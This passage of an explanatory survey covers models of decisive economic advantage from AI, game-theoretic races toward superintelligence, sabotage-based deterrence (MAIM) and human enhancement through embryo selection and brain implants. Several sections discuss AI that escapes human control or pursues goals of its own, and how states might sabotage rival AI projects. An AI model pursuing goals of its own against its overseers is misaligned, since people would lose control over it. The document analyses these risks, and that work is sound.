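Members of a winning bloc might fear, like Bostrom's coup plotters, that a majority of them would later exclude the rest in the same way. Davidson replies that a bloc might take the risk, or use AI to make binding promises. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. The government could do this only while it can control whoever owns the AI.

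A company might find it easier than a country to stick to such a plan, because it decides what it sells. But it would have to overtake the rest of the world's physical capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. Suppose it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals matched its AI. It would have to double its factories and robots about once a month, which would give it $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the relevant doubling time was the shorter one that AI could achieve after a burst of self-improvement, but he still considers success unlikely.

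### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. In a separate argument, Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could claim much of the rest. If countries took space resources in proportion to their output, their shares would stay the same but might become permanent. A country with 90 percent of world output would normally lose its lead after reaching the limits of technology, because others would catch up. But if it had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's energy, better technology would not help them catch up. To increase its share, the country would need some extra advantage from being first.

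*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes such an advantage in building a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors around the sun. The first collectors power the mining and manufacture of later ones. In one published plan, miners extract 99 percent of the material in the last four years of a 31-year project. A rival that started four years after this feedback loop began would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. The owner of the collectors closest to the sun could also shade everyone else's. Current law does not forbid any of this.

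The numbers depend on technology that nobody has and on rivals waiting for years. A country that could build self-replicating industry in space could presumably also build it on Earth, and its rivals would start as soon as they could. Davidson guessed that growth on Earth could produce a decisive advantage before space mattered. If so, settling space would mainly make an existing advantage harder to reverse.

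### The RAND model

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, the part of his argument he is least certain about. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, combines copying and the forces that widen a lead in one model. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until followers cannot catch up. A large but shrinking lead does not qualify.

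The model has a leader and a follower, and AI can do any work that humans can. It tracks four gaps between them:

- *x*, the gap in the quality of their AI technology
- *z*, the gap in deployment, meaning how much they use AI across the economy
- *h*, the gap in hardware such as chips and data centers
- *κ*, the gap in other capital.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means equality, and doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader that is twice as rich becomes four times and then 16 times as rich. After the leader's initial advantage has faded, the first three gaps change each year by

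- technology: λₓ*x* + β · min(*z*, *h*)
- deployment: ρ*x* + λ_z*z* − τ · max(*z* − *h*, 0)
- hardware: μ*y* + λ_h*h*,

where *y* = 0.3*κ* + 0.7(*x* + min(*z*, *h*)) is the income gap. A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, for example through copying. The other letters measure how much using AI improves it (β), how much better AI increases its use (ρ), how much income goes into hardware (μ) and how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment (τ).

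Sytsma distinguishes four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly capital adjusts.

| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Feedback between technology and deployment decides whether the gaps widen | The leader may use its higher income to escape the shortage first |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same feedback decides, but the income gap takes longer to appear | Technology, hardware and capital can reinforce one another after delays |

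With enough hardware, the gaps close only if

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ.

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink at 20 percent a year if left alone, so that λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though the follower is copying and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. If λₓ is positive, AI progress reinforces itself. Deployment gaps always tend to close in this model, so λₓλ_z is then negative and the leader pulls away however weak the other feedback is.

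When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the main condition for catching up becomes λₓ(λ_h + μ) > βμ. A leader that does not meet this condition can spend its higher income on chips, making the shortage a barrier for its rival.

### How often the leader pulls away

Sytsma drew most of the values at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, each run covering 20 years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Extreme dominance meant that the leader's income was 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

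| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Overall, about 51 percent of runs (2,024) reached a 100-fold gap. In about 21 percent, the model's conditions implied that the follower would catch up. In the other 28 percent, the leader was pulling away but was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

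AI progress reinforced itself in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove two.

These shares depend on the chosen range of λₓ, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed self-reinforcing AI progress. About 78 percent of those runs ended in extreme dominance, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing progress only a 20 percent chance would put the chance of extreme dominance at about 20 percent.

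The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times faster, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. The ranges for β and ρ also favour the leader. Their product averages 0.25, more than twice the largest value that λₓλ_z can take when both gaps tend to close.

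### Acting early against a leader

Sytsma also tested policies that a follower adopts once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines chip controls with limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit the leader's sales in other countries. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years.

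| Policy | Strength | AI progress reinforces itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. When AI progress reinforces itself, strong denial works about 25 percent of the time if it begins early, and its success rate falls quickly as the gap grows. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach a 100-fold gap was about 10 years in runs where AI progress reinforces itself and 14.5 years in the others. Some leaders needed only three years.

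The conclusion about timing fits the runs with self-reinforcing progress better than the runs without it. In the others, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and going from weak to strong denial triples the success rate.

The policies also do poorly against self-reinforcing progress in large part because of how Sytsma defined them. Even strong denial lowers λₓ by only 0.06, which makes it negative in about one in eight of the draws where it was positive. A policy that slowed the leader's research more might do better, if a follower had any way to impose it.

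### Military interference and loss of control

Davidson deliberately leaves out military action, and Sytsma's model tracks income but not military power. A follower that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to sabotage or attack the leader while it still could, and a ten-year contest would give it time to prepare. Nuclear weapons would also limit what the leader could demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia. A much richer country might eventually overcome this deterrent, but neither model shows how large an income gap that would take.

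Sytsma's model also has no third countries, alliances, or explicit trade between the blocs, so it cannot test Davidson's claim that a leader would have to restrict its own trade to win.

Both models also leave out loss of control over the AI. Sytsma assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and Davidson counts the work of a country's AI as part of that country's strength. If the AI had goals of its own, a country could produce 99 percent of the world's output and still have little say in how that output was used. Fear of losing the lead would make this more likely by pushing the country to hand its factories and research over to the AI as quickly as possible. Even if the AI obeyed, the models measure only how much each bloc produces, not how much of it would go to its people.

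## How rivals behave when they believe the first will win

Governments and companies that believe the first superintelligence will win can act on that belief long before anyone has built one, whether or not the belief is true. They have a reason to cut corners on safety, and to spy on or attack a rival that seems likely to finish first. Most research on the subject treats the contest as a game in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

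### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of a race to build AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so when *e* = 1 it is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

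Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team lets the leader win only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader's safety is

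*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead exceeds the enmity.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, the risk is 40 percent.

Adding teams makes close races more likely. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). With *e* = 1, the average risk is therefore about 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

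Knowledge of rivals can also raise the danger. If two bitter enemies knew neither their own capability nor each other's, each would do best to choose *s* = 0.5, and the risk would be 50 percent. Full knowledge raises the average risk to 67 percent, because the capability gap is below 0.5 in three races out of four, and in those races the leader cuts its precautions further.

The model assumes that every team wants to race. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory, although most people would presumably prefer a foreign victory to human extinction.

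### When racing is the best reply

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leave open whether racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is worthwhile. AGI could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

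Accelerating against a restrained rival brings an expected gain, before the cost, of

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

For example, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, then *g* = 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

| What happens | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
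| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *g* is greater than *c*. When *c* is 30, each country does better by matching its rival's choice. Both holding back and both accelerating are then stable, so the countries need to trust each other to hold back. In this model, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a *g*/*c* chance that its rival will too, which is two-thirds here. If *c* were 200, a 10 percent chance would be enough.

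Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and ordinary AI earns money in the meantime. A country that breaks an agreement to hold back can expect its rival to accelerate in every later round. This threat works best when AGI is probably far off and mutual restraint earns more than mutual acceleration. It weakens as AGI approaches, because fewer rounds remain to punish cheating. It also requires each country to notice when the other cheats.

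### When a moratorium serves each country

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how bad a loss of control would have to be for two self-interested states to pause. They measure the harm from losing control, *C*, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, which can exceed 1. In their model, pausing carries no risk of catastrophe and winning by racing carries a 15 percent risk, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

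Let *W* be the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all), and let σ be the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. *P* is a state's chance of winning if both pause, and *s* = 0.85 is the safety of racing. With *k* = (1 − *s*)/σ, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*k*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival if

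*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*k* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these minimum values of *C*:

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the same position as RAND's countries with *c* = 30. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty or a smaller prize makes pausing easier.

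A large lead can make a moratorium harder to keep. When σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both paused, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent, so the laggard races unless *C* is at least 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

Under a "pause" in this model, one of the two states still builds superintelligence, but does so safely, so the result supports slow and careful development more directly than a permanent ban. The model also assumes that pausing removes all the risk, which is a generous assumption in favor of pausing.

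Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see *C* as high. They cite international safety summits, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is good evidence of concern, but not of how much military advantage a government would give up.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some American advocates of racing want a government programme like the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of these advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing exposes a state to war, loss of control and the collapse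 of its own democracy.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the project is finished, which makes war more likely. The rival might not attack if it did not understand the danger, but then it would not be racing either. The racing state could try to keep the project secret, but the data centers and power supplies would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. Spying creates a similar difficulty, because a rival whose spying succeeds keeps up, while one whose spying fails may attack.

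An AI system would probably have to improve very rapidly to gain a decisive advantage over every army and every other AI system. Its developers would then have little time to find ways of controlling it, and a system able to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. Even if it obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign powers.

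Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as RAND's game with *c* = 30. Their payoff table swaps the two one-sided outcomes, which would make restraint best in every case. After correcting this, restraint is worth 10 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, while racing is worth 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races. A state should therefore hold back if there is even an 11 percent chance that its rival will.

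Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples requires far more trust. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as that disaster. A government concerned only with survival would therefore build it, and would refrain only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Including the risks of war and dictatorship would lower that figure, but they do not estimate those risks. They make a strong case that racing is dangerous, but leave it unclear how good inspections would have to be.

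Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible because arms control works best for weapons that are easy to distinguish from civilian technology and are not part of the wider economy. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so no economy depends on it, and training it would probably require enormous data centers. But the companies that train the strongest models also sell them to ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make inspections harder.

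### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to rely on sabotage more than on treaties. They argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. But a state that tried to monopolise superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. If every state expects such sabotage, none will attempt a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

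A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project and then secretly damage its training runs, for example through hackers or blackmailed employees. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally fire missiles at data centers. Building data centers underground would offer some protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

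Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

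He gives the first premise a probability of about 70 percent and each of the other two about 60 percent, assuming that those before it are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

China must detect the danger before it can respond. Many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and spies can more easily report what a laboratory has built than what it will lead to. Delaney replies that American companies probably cannot keep China from following their work, and that a takeoff lasting months or years would give it time to react. China might notice a much faster takeoff too late, while a much slower one would let it keep up and give it less reason to attack.

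A related objection is that there is no obvious threshold, because a company can enlarge its training runs a little at a time, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the threat probably still makes it more cautious. China could also show its limits by starting with minor sabotage. This reply is more convincing if the contest moves slowly enough for each side to interpret the other's signals.

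The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr is more worried about escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, so the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is not credible. If leaders did believe it, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over an ambiguous report. He adds that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

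Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as partial answers, that states could rely on cyberattacks, publish the steps they would take to escalate, and build data centers far from cities. AI inspectors might one day check a site and report only whether it complied. Delaney notes that computing capacity is fairly easy to sabotage because it is so concentrated. He also thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about world domination, although hawks could make backing down look weak.

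MAIM also requires states to leave some of their projects open to attack. Delaney suggests that its supporters should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, since rivals must be able to see what is happening and interfere. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A company would struggle to let in Chinese intelligence while keeping out everyone else.

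Mazarr prefers mutual promises not to attack, combined with good intelligence gathering, continued investment in AI, and infrastructure that can survive an attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could dominate. If he is right, China may never have reason to accept Delaney's first premise, and threatening war would be needlessly dangerous. But if progress is sudden, his plan would give little protection to a country that fell behind.

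### Letting rivals catch up

In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) recommend deliberately making rivals vulnerable to one another. In their recommended scenario, "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Developers publish all AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The powers also enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side's computing capacity is exposed to attack by the other. Larsen and colleagues do not consider this the most likely future.

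Daniel Kokotajlo is one of them, and publishing everything fits his earlier correction about secret ideas. A project with no private research has few ways to build a long lead. Openness would also let other countries check that nobody was breaking the agreed limits.

In the Armstrong model, however, adding teams and telling them about one another increase the danger, and Plan A does both. The model leaves teams free to trade safety for speed, while Plan A depends on enforced limits to stop them. If the agreement collapsed in, say, 2035, dozens of developers would be almost level and would know it. That looks like a more dangerous starting point than a race between two companies, although no single company could easily take control.

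### Proposals to pace development

In late 2026 the leaders of the two American companies with the strongest models called for limits on the race between them. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company that is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, Amodei added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

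On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a numerical limit. Companies would agree not to cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. The limit uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

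Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. He also warned that a limit on this kind of training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives his example of GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

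Both objections matter for trust. A company that cannot check its rival's score has little reason to believe the rival is holding back. A company could also obey the limit exactly and continue to race. Kaplan's post discusses outside evaluators working inside the companies, which might help with checking scores. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

China is the most disputed part of Amodei's plan. He argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily. If the four-month average gap between the best closed and open-weight models fairly measures that lead, the total delay could be only about four months. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that even this approach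 helps China.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots or puts AI to better use in its factories. He also thinks Amodei is inconsistent in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would remain a controllable weapon. That criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei says China's projects would also run alignment risks, and describes military domination as the danger if the projects avoided those risks.

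Bauschard's other objection is that a large American lead could convince China that it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Amodei's rule closely resembles the result of the Armstrong model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But safety in that model equals the lead divided by the enmity, so if trying to preserve a lead makes China more hostile, the United States could get further ahead and still have less room for caution.

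## Whether enhanced humans could keep pace with AI

Limits on AI development would protect human power, but some of the people building AI have proposed raising human ability to match AI's instead. If superintelligence is coming and power goes to the most capable, people could keep their power by becoming superintelligent or by joining with superintelligent systems.

### The argument for merging

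Sam Altman argued for merging humans with AI in *The Merge* (2017). He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans might serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. He used "merge" loosely, to include both putting electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

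Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues for a "symbiosis" with AI by pointing to what humans did to other primates. Once humans became much smarter, he said in an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, they pushed other primates into small habitats. He wants this symbiosis partly so that governments and large corporations do not have a monopoly on machine intelligence. He also thinks people communicate too slowly. *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat* (Ma, 2024) reports that he expects AI to get bored with humans and find it "like talking to a tree", because humans communicate at a few bits per second and AI at terabits.

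The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans and AI to merge. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that around 2045, nanotechnology will connect brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud" and give people millions of times the computing power they were born with.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument in 2010. He described four possible outcomes for people in a world with superintelligent systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation would cut people off from progress. Inferiority would make their lives less significant, and might not be workable alongside machines that think so much faster. That left integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. His argument is that integration would be the best outcome, but it does not show that integration will be available.

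Chalmers also allowed that enhancement might come after superintelligent AI, perhaps because its makers had designed it to value human enhancement. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman's version "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". A superintelligence that wanted this would already be fairly well aligned, so merging could protect people from a hostile one only if the enhancement came first or at least kept pace.

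### Genes and drugs

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's genome and predicts which child would be the most intelligent. If the parents choose the best of *n* embryos, the average gain in IQ points over a random choice is roughly

7.5 × *i*(*n*) × *r*.

Here 7.5 is the approximate standard deviation of the genetic differences between siblings, *i*(*n*) is the average highest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, and *r* is the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1. In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom published estimates for near-perfect prediction. In 2019, the geneticist Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that selecting among ten embryos with the predictors then available would gain about 2.5 points, which implies an *r* of about 0.22.

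| Embryos | Gain if *r* = 1 | Gain if *r* = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 4.1 |

Predictors have improved since then. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect, was telling prospective clients it could add more than six IQ points. But even a gain of 19 points would leave most of these children within the existing human range, and a child conceived at the end of 2026 will not turn 20 until 2047. If AI developers produce two generations of models a year, they will produce about 40 in that time.

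Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection, in which a laboratory grows eggs and sperm from the best embryo's stem cells, makes new embryos from them and selects again. They thought ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by as much as 130 points, though nobody knows what an IQ that high would mean. Researchers have grown working eggs from mouse stem cells, but had not done so with human cells by 2025. The method would shorten the generations before the final child's birth, but that child would still need two decades to grow up.

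Gene editing changes genetic variants directly. Intelligence depends on thousands of them, nearly all with tiny effects, so a large gain would require many accurate edits. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Editing an adult's cells would avoid the wait for a child, but the edits would have to reach billions of neurons in an already developed brain. *Biointelligence explosion*, which supports genetic enhancement, predicts that gains across the generations will take hundreds of years, perhaps thousands.

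Drugs work within hours but do much less. A 2020 meta-analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved healthy adults' performance on cognitive tests by about 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil by about 0.12. On an IQ scale, these gains would be about three points and two points. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave such drugs to 40 volunteers solving a difficult packing problem. The volunteers tried harder but found worse solutions.

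### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records signals from neurons, and software translates them into commands. Neuralink's robot sews threads carrying more than 1,000 electrodes into the brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down, received the first of these implants on 28 January 2024. He can now move a cursor and play chess by thinking, as Vance describes in the magazine article *The Merge*.

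In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Neuralink has not announced how long the trial will last. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies so far.

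Other groups have restored speech. An implant from the University of California, Davis, let one man with ALS speak with 99 percent accuracy over two years of daily home use (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). In September, Paradromics announced that its first participant had talked with her grandchildren by phone.

These medical results are remarkable, but they restore abilities that most people already have. Musk told Axios in 2018 that symbiosis with AI was probably about a decade away. By 2024 he was saying that Neuralink might offer implants to healthy people after thousands of patients had used them safely for years. Neuralink has had about 30 patients in almost three years, so it is a long way from reaching that point.

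Newer companies want to reach more of the brain with less surgery. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced $252 million of funding in January 2026. Its founders plan to read neural activity with ultrasound, which can penetrate centimetres into the brain, whereas today's electrodes reach a few millimetres. Ultrasound can resolve details down to about 100 microns, but a cube of cortex that wide holds dozens of neurons, so the company hopes to add proteins that make the neurons' activity easier to detect. Delivering them would probably take a gene therapy that does not exist yet and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per adult. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, one founder says the work "will probably take many years".

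Kurzweil has joined Subsense, which wants people to inhale particles that a magnetic headset would control. The company is still experimenting on mice, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

It is also unclear how much a perfect interface would help. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, in activities from typing to solving Rubik's cubes, although their senses take in about a billion. If so, the main bottleneck is in the brain, and a faster interface would not remove it. Neuralink's figures fit this estimate. In 2024 Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second with his implant, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. An interface might still pick up thoughts that never affect behaviour, or give the brain something like extra memory,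 and Zheng and Meister's estimate is little help in judging either possibility.

Amdahl's law applies here as well. Someone who spends a tenth of the working day typing and speaking to AI, and the rest thinking, would work only 11 percent faster with an instant connection.

Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to work on turning brain signals into text without surgery. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to AI with their thoughts, and that it will feel like an extension of themselves. She imagines a morning in 2027 when an AI agent has already spent more than a day on her research. She glances at its graphs, and a headband passes on her wish for clearer labels. The headband would be very convenient, but the AI is doing most of the research, and it would do just as much if she typed.

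### Cyborg horses and the Model T

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that humans cannot be enhanced to keep pace with AI. They compare enhancing humans to building cyborg horses with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. They argue that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the car first, even if others had started on the horse 20 years earlier.

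One objection to brain implants is that screens already put information into the brain, and the visual system is good at absorbing it. To be useful, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with a person's existing beliefs and skills, which is harder. Scientists do not know how the brain stores these. If they began to find out, AI researchers might be able to use the discovery before biologists could. And an AI could do whatever an enhanced person did, perhaps ten thousand times faster and on a million computers at once.

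In 1993, Vinge thought that joining people to computers might be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. The evidence so far supports Yudkowsky and Soares instead. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, while brain implants help people move cursors and speak.

The analogy of horses losing to cars leaves out drivers, who benefited from cars without having to outrun them. Altman's looser kind of merging, in which people work closely with AI, is more like driving. It gives people power as long as AI needs their direction, or at least follows it.

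Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to enhance themselves, because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger. This goal is more modest than keeping pace with AI, since a small number of exceptional researchers could make a large difference to alignment without being a match for a superintelligence. But researchers produced by embryo selection would need time to grow up. Even if the world delayed superintelligence until 2040, as *AI 2040* recommends, a child conceived now would be about 13. Embryo selection would therefore come too late to help without a long halt to AI research, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement is no substitute for a halt.

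### Whether people improve a machine's work

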